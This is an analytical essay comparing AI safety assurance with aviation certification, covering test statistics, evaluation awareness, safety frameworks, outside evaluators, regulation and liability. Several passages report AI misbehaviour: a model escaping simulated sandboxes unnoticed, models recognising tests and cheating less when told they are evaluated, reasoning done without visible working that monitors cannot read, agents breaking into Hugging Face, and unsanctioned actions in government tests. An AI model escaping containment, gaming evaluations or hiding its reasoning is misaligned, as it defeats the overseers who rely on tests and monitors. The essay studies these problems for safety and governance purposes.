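An aircraft maker would need about three billion test hours without a particular failure to show that it occurs less than once in a billion hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies of its software running in simulators would still take 34 years. If the failure occurred once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault would also change the software, so strictly the engineers would have to start again.

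AI companies can run many more trials than that in parallel, but they also have many more uses to worry about. The next table assumes a million uses a day:

| Test runs without failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

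Three million runs may be practical for a short, cheap task that a computer can grade. A company can learn a lot about common failures, such as rude answers or broken code, from this kind of testing. But even one catastrophic failure in 1,000 days is far too many. A company would need about a trillion clean runs to limit such failures to one in 1,000 years at this level of use.

Russell's limit, an annual risk below one in 100 million, would be even harder to show by observation alone. It would take about 300 million years without a loss of control, and the first loss of control might leave no survivors.

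### Aviation cannot test its software either

These numbers are also a problem for the critics, because aviation lacks such test data for its own software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered shortcuts as well as direct testing. Engineers might fix each bug as it appears, plot how the time between failures grows, and extend the curve, but they found that this also required far too much testing. Engineers also couldn't run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates together, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently when failures are so rare.

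Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One of their arguments concerns what an observer should expect after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $s$ hours is

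$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, and only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Greater confidence requires reasons beyond the test results. Littlewood and Strigini considered good engineering practice as one such reason, and found that combining it with test results let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but nowhere near one failure in a billion hours.

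Aviation relies on those other reasons. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and independent people must check many of them. The standard does not convert meeting these objectives into a failure rate. Designers also keep critical software simple and predictable, and change it cautiously. The methods are mainly code reviews, analysis and testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "quite elementary". They are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them, and the record at step 7 suggests that they work.

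Even that record cannot show that the target has been met. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, they take 60 years to fly three billion hours, and manufacturers replace much of the software in that time.

The accusation that AI companies lack aviation's test data is correct for wings but misleading for software, where aviation's advantage is a way to learn more from a test than its result. For the most critical software, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Because they can read the code, these tests also help them show that all of it can be reached. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as going "from something measured to something useful". AI evaluators have no comparable theory for inferring from 1,000 refusals how a model would respond to requests they did not try.

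### What AI developers could copy

AI companies could adopt much of aviation's process now. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that trusting any system requires at least knowing exactly which version is in use, where its parts came from and which evidence applies to it. With such records, Anthropic might have taken less than eleven months to notice that a safeguard was missing from its contractor traffic. The records would help less in predicting how a model will behave. A reviewer can usually predict the effect of a line of flight software by reading it, but nobody can read a page of training data and predict its effect on a model.

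A company cannot make the model itself simple, but it can simplify what surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. They point out that a civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Establishing this does not require running a reactor for a billion hours. Similarly, a model without access to a bank account cannot empty it, however the model behaves.

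This argument depends on the barrier working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments meant to limit what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its real attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. A strong barrier can therefore still support an argument from design, but a company cannot assume that a barrier that contained earlier models will contain newer ones.

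Nuclear engineers also choose design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that a plant can survive them, so they don't have to analyze every possible tsunami. An AI company could similarly define the most capable attacker it intends to resist, including the attacker's skill, budget and time, and test against that. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI risks vary in so many ways that a list of such events may leave gaps. They recommend working through all eight steps for some representative applications, which would at least show whether the methods are adequate anywhere.

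Operating experience is the hardest of aviation's advantages to copy. A popular AI product gets more use in a week than most aircraft get in their lifetimes, which provides good evidence about common failures. But a new model may behave differently from earlier ones, so it starts with almost no record of its own, and years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the first model capable of causing one.

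That makes recovery more important. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices it, and whether anyone could then reverse it. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, so it needs much stronger evidence beforehand than a company that runs the same model on its own servers and can withdraw it after a day.

### When a model recognizes the test

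The rule of three holds only if the test runs resemble ordinary use. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would have produced more passing results without improving the estimate of how the cars performed on the road.

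AI models can also recognize that they are, or may be, under test, though usually nobody has programmed them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) covers tests that the institute ran on models before their release. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

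To see what this could do to the bound, suppose that a model recognizes a fraction $a$ of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so after $n$ clean runs the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

If the model recognizes 96% of tests ($a = 0.96$), 1,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 40 unrecognized ones. The highest likely failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.5%, which at a million uses a day means 75,000 daily failures instead of 3,000. If the model recognized every test, clean results would put no limit on the failure rate.

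This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is under test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity to try to detect when awareness affected behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts received scores that should mean awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. If all those runs were worthless as evidence, 1,000 clean runs would give a bound of about 0.5%. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

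In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. If the effect is general, a test that the model recognizes as a test could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

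Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or an incorrect purpose for the evaluation moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

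An error in that direction would make the bound too pessimistic, which is safer than the reverse. But engineers can correct for an error only if they know its direction, and in AI tests the direction seems to vary with the model and the task. These errors may also become harder to detect. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing anything down may also be able to recognize a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

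One remedy is to build tests from real use. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses it to replay earlier conversations and forecast its behavior, then checks the forecasts against what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that in these replays, models showed signs of recognizing a test at rates much closer to those in real use than they did in traditional tests. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replays correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

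This method is about as close as AI companies have come to how engineers validate a model of a wing, but it works least well for the failures that safety frameworks address. OpenAI notes that replays capture only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current use. By the rule of three, even three million clean replays would not rule out a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because researchers must also simulate the files, websites and other software an agent would act on, and a capable model may notice if any of them seem fake.

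## Who can stop a release that fails the company's own standard?

A new airliner cannot enter service without a type certificate. In the United States, the manufacturer first settles with the FAA which airworthiness rules apply. If the design has a novel feature that no rule covers, the FAA writes a special condition for it. The manufacturer then carries out the agreed analyses and tests, and the FAA issues the certificate once it finds that the design complies. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order airlines to make a repair before flying the aircraft again, or ground every aircraft of that type.

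Frontier AI models need no such certificate. When a model does not meet its developer's own safety framework, the people best placed to stop its release work for the developer.

### A certificate that Boeing helped to issue

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. They stay on the manufacturer's payroll. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

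During development, Boeing greatly increased the power of the flight software that later contributed to the two crashes. The software could move the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, compared with 0.6 degrees in the earlier design. It could also activate at low speeds. Two Boeing pilots concealed the low-speed change from the FAA staff who decided how much training airline pilots would need, and Boeing admitted the deception in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training light because it had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

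The FAA was also slow to use the power it had kept. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on March 13, after most other regulators.

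An outside authority can therefore fail when it relies on the manufacturer for staff and information. But Boeing could not end the grounding by revising its own idea of what was safe. American airlines had to wait 20 months for the FAA to approve the corrected aircraft.

### Enforcement from within

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, staff draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. They need the board and the trust to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create.

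Anthropic has added some internal checks. At least 200 employees see the complete report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to a board member, among others. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. These measures make it harder to break the rules quietly, but none of them lets an objector stop a release.

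The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX at least answered to the FAA, which could withdraw their authority, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer answers to the company itself. OpenAI also decides internally, although a committee of its board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares company commitments with other forms of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates the commitments as "failing" on four and "strained" on the other two, but rates the US rules for AI in medical devices as strained on only one. The commitments rate worse partly because AI companies define the risks, choose the tests, and can revise the commitments without anyone else's consent.

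### How a promise became a goal

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A footnote allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

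That month, Anthropic also disclosed some small breaches of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It said it had doubled the interval between tests because the shorter one led to rushed work. An airline that misses a mandatory inspection may have an equally good argument for a longer interval, but it has to persuade the regulator.

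On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but nobody outside the company had to approve the change before it took effect.

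The rewrite of February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), went much further. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include its existing level 3 protections. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers such as states, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

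The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress against them. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom any company has without a policy.

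### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective-action problem: the total risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. Suppose that five equally advanced developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

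If one developer pauses, the chance falls to about 3.9%. But without the most careful company's influence, the other four might become less cautious. If the risk from each rises from 1% to 1.3%, the total reaches about 5.1%, slightly higher than if no one had paused. In this example, the pause reduces the total risk only if each remaining developer's risk rises by less than about a quarter.

The argument depends on how competitors would react. Anthropic fears that the least careful developers would set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do safety research, but its policy includes no estimate of how much the risk from other developers would grow. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

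Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later defended it with reservations. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions, which they thought was the best option.

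They also repeat Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Boeing had a similar incentive to play down its software. Aviation addresses such incentives by having someone else make the finding and punishing anyone who deceives them, whereas Anthropic reduced the burden that the finding would trigger.

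Williams and Freund still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. In their view, the company is still largely judging its own work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 1, 2026) that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. Written exceptions do not fully answer him, because his evidence includes what staff said. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic in an earlier online discussion that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy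 bound them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic conceded that he and others had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the only enforcement the old policy had, which was that people would be angry if Anthropic broke it. Goals that the company openly calls nonbinding will provoke less anger if it misses them. He does not think Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would, and he would rather it abandon the commitment openly than silently.

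In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, does not cover the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. The promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its "strong argument" for a model's safety is strong enough.

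Aircraft makers also compete fiercely, but one that delays a design to meet a safety rule knows its rivals must meet the same rule. If the collective-action problem is a good reason for a company not to bind itself alone, it is an equally good reason for an outside body to bind all the companies. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic implies it should campaign harder for regulation.

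### Evaluators with desks but no veto

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

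This is a large change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February Risk Report, had drawn on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic cut from the public one. Embedded staff can look for problems the company missed, while reviewers who work from documents depend on the company to have written the problem down.

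Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions of sensitive material, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with banks is weakest on power. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He is right that METR cannot hold back a model, but he goes too far in concluding that it is no meaningful check at all, since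 its published criticism has already led Anthropic to revise its arguments.

Anthropic's timetable for formal reviews has the same limit. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. After the chief executive approves the report, it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of them. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

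Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, another AI safety research company, as its first assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

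Two of the assignments show how narrow the scope can be. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to tell what it could not see.

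In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they do not have employee-level access. Apollo Research itself had set a higher standard seven weeks earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise while a company is training it or using it internally, and that meaningful testing requires employee-level access.

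At both companies, the chief executive could release a model without the evaluators' approval, even on the day they published an alarming finding about it.

### What the law can block

Governments have begun to regulate frontier models, but mostly by requiring companies to publish plans and report problems. The table compares these rules, as of early December 2026, with type certification.

| Rule | In force | Highest penalty | Can an authority stop a release? |
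|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | Yes | Fines, grounding, loss of the certificate | Yes, before service and afterward |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No, only penalties for a breach |
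| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, only penalties for a breach |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Yes | None | Not under the order, though export controls have had that effect |

The EU's rules come closest to aviation's. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That last power resembles a regulator's power to ground a fleet. But the Act doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's code of practice, which requires a safety margin, is voluntary. Companies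 that sign it send the Commission their frameworks and a report on each model, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply.

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes materially false claims about following it. But a developer can legally change its framework, including by lowering a standard it expects to miss, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

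A promise in a company's better-known safety policy may have no force under SB 53 unless the company repeats it in the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and says its Responsible Scaling Policy does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI also has a second document for its legal duties.

SB 53 also covers only models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than that, which suggests some very capable models could fall outside parts of the law.

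New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended version dropped that prohibition. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

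For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The US Commerce Department is the only authority known to have forced a leading American developer to withdraw its models, and it used a law written for another purpose. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing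 system in practice.

Under this system, the government can veto a release, as a regulator can, but it has not published the requirements a model must meet. Boeing can read the rules for a wing before designing one, whereas The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. In April, Mowshowitz had anticipated the objection that a government with an arbitrary veto over models could use it as leverage for other ends. Regulating AI like aircraft, as some critics want, would require both a power to refuse releases and a standard that limits how officials use that power.

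### Could borrowed words become duties?

Courts might enforce safety standards that no legislature has made compulsory. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry weight in American negligence law. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so harm someone to whom they owed that care. Courts often look to an industry's customs to decide what is reasonable, but they can find that a whole industry has been careless.

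The classic example is a 1932 case about tugboats. Two tugs had lost barges of coal in a storm after missing a weather warning, because neither had a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Some scholars put the principle as a formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is contested. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

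$$P \times L > B$$

where $P$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ is the size of the loss and $B$ is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that a $20 million safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so a developer that skips the safeguard is negligent by this test. AI companies rarely publish an estimate of $P$, but a court could hear experts and form its own view.

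Kierans and colleagues apply this to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's voluntary guidance suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. They conclude that many AI companies may already be in breach of a duty of care because they appear to have no such plan. In their view, when a company publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to a standard, it becomes easier to show that the standard is reasonable.

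If they are right, the terms companies borrowed from engineering could gain legal force. A plaintiff could show the jury a company's promise of "defense in depth", then call a reactor engineer to explain what the phrase requires. The company's risk assessments could also count against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that in product liability cases, courts admit a company's safety reports as evidence that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it.

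*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that following the industry's standard could also help a developer rebut a charge of recklessness, provided the standard stands up to "logical scrutiny". Companies that jointly write a weak standard might therefore gain some legal protection by following it, although relying on custom did not protect the tugboat owner.

Kierans and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that a company without a plan to halt would be liable for any damage that followed, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company owed them a duty and that the missing plan caused the harm. Causation would be hard to prove if a stranger had misused the model or if an AI agent had acted unpredictably. They acknowledge that negligence law applies after harm has occurred and cannot prevent every harm. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than any company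 could pay.

As a remedy, Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting the liability of AI companies that obtain federal safety certification. The idea is based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has limited the liability of American nuclear reactor operators since 1957. Companies would have a financial reason to accept an outside judge, but a company that declined the limit could still release an uncertified model.

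A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, may test these ideas. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has publicly described its approach as "safety through redundancy", so the state could ask what redundant safeguards there were between the agents and the internet. If a court treats such statements as evidence of what a developer owes the public, other companies will have a reason to make their safeguards match their statements, but also a reason to take the easier step of deleting the statements.

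## Has partial adoption changed what AI companies decide?

Defenders of the frameworks can argue, without claiming that AI matches aviation, that a company able to overrule its own framework may still decide differently because it has one. Before anyone knows what a model can do, the framework records which results would matter and how the company should respond. It also makes a particular person responsible for the decision. Once a threshold is public, staff who get a worrying result can point to that threshold, and an executive who wants to release the model anyway has to explain why. A company without a framework can decide what counts as dangerous after the model is finished, when customers are waiting.

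A decision supports this reply only if the framework called for something, the company did it, and the company probably would not have done it otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the law, bad publicity and commercial interest can all lead a company to the same decision.

### How much have companies adopted?

The most detailed measurement is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

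| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk there is and how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most in governance, where they can copy one another's practices without any scientific advance. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to fix by copying, since even the companies' best practices combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance.

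Anthropic's score of 34% reflects the commitments it made, whether or not they were good ones or the company kept them, so it doesn't show how careful Anthropic is compared with an aircraft maker. The scoring also involves judgment, and the criteria come from a scheme that one of the SaferAI researchers had helped devise. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since it was scored.

The SaferAI researchers conclude that frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account. This is compatible with the reply from partial adoption, which depends only on frameworks helping companies improve. But the scores rate the frameworks as written, so evidence for the reply has to come from what companies did.

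### The work behind level 3

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best example. Its policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check prompts and answers for dangerous material.

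In tests that Anthropic reported earlier that year, the filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised the cost of running the model by about 24%. Few customers would ask to pay more for this protection. The law does not explain the decision either, since the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025 and California's law came later. Publicity may explain part of it, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and would have been embarrassed to miss its own standard. However, the framework's supporters were counting on that embarrassment to make the company keep to the standard.

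In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes what happened inside the company. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, mainly to create "forcing functions", goals that a company would work hard to meet because failing would be embarrassing. He did not expect the policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause.

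Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The company had to invent filters, and engineers had to build them into its products and keep them running cheaply as those products changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They all knew from the policy that the company's leaders had chosen this goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work.

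Writing down the case for level 3 also had an effect. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard, and Karnofsky says that staff who consider weakening a filter often remark that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A safety case should have this effect, and even this imperfect one apparently did.

Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. Because the weights are large, such a limit slows theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. But Karnofsky worries that this focus drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Staff also disagreed about whether level 3 security had to stop sophisticated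 insiders. He thinks this was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the version that didn't require this even without the data limits.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and has reasons to present its policy favorably. His account is still useful because he credits the policy he replaced and admits he is unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort. He wrote that more than nine months after the release, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from such models was high, despite running a large randomized trial. So the framework changed what Anthropic did, but Karnofsky leaves open whether it made the public much safer.

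### OpenAI's first High and Critical models

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry, the first time it had treated a model as High under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, added monitors that checked conversations about biology, and prepared to suspend users who broke the rules. In February 2026, it designated GPT-5.3-Codex its first High model in cybersecurity and offered fuller access to people who verified their identity and did defensive work.

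OpenAI did add safeguards when it made these designations, although the wording of its framework may not guarantee any particular safeguard, as Coggins and colleagues argue. The safeguards affected the terms of release but did not keep either product off the market. The framework is not the only plausible reason OpenAI added them. Anthropic had taken the same precaution with Opus 4 eight weeks before ChatGPT agent appeared, and OpenAI would have looked careless if it had done much less.

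The delay of Astra in August 2026 was more costly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it introduced new safety practices. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level even during development. On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid falling behind.

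OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company about to sell shares would want to avoid a second break-in. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the break-in had started a broader change in how the AI companies thought about building more powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several other incidents from the same period, including 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Altman's explanation was broader than the cybersecurity threshold. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

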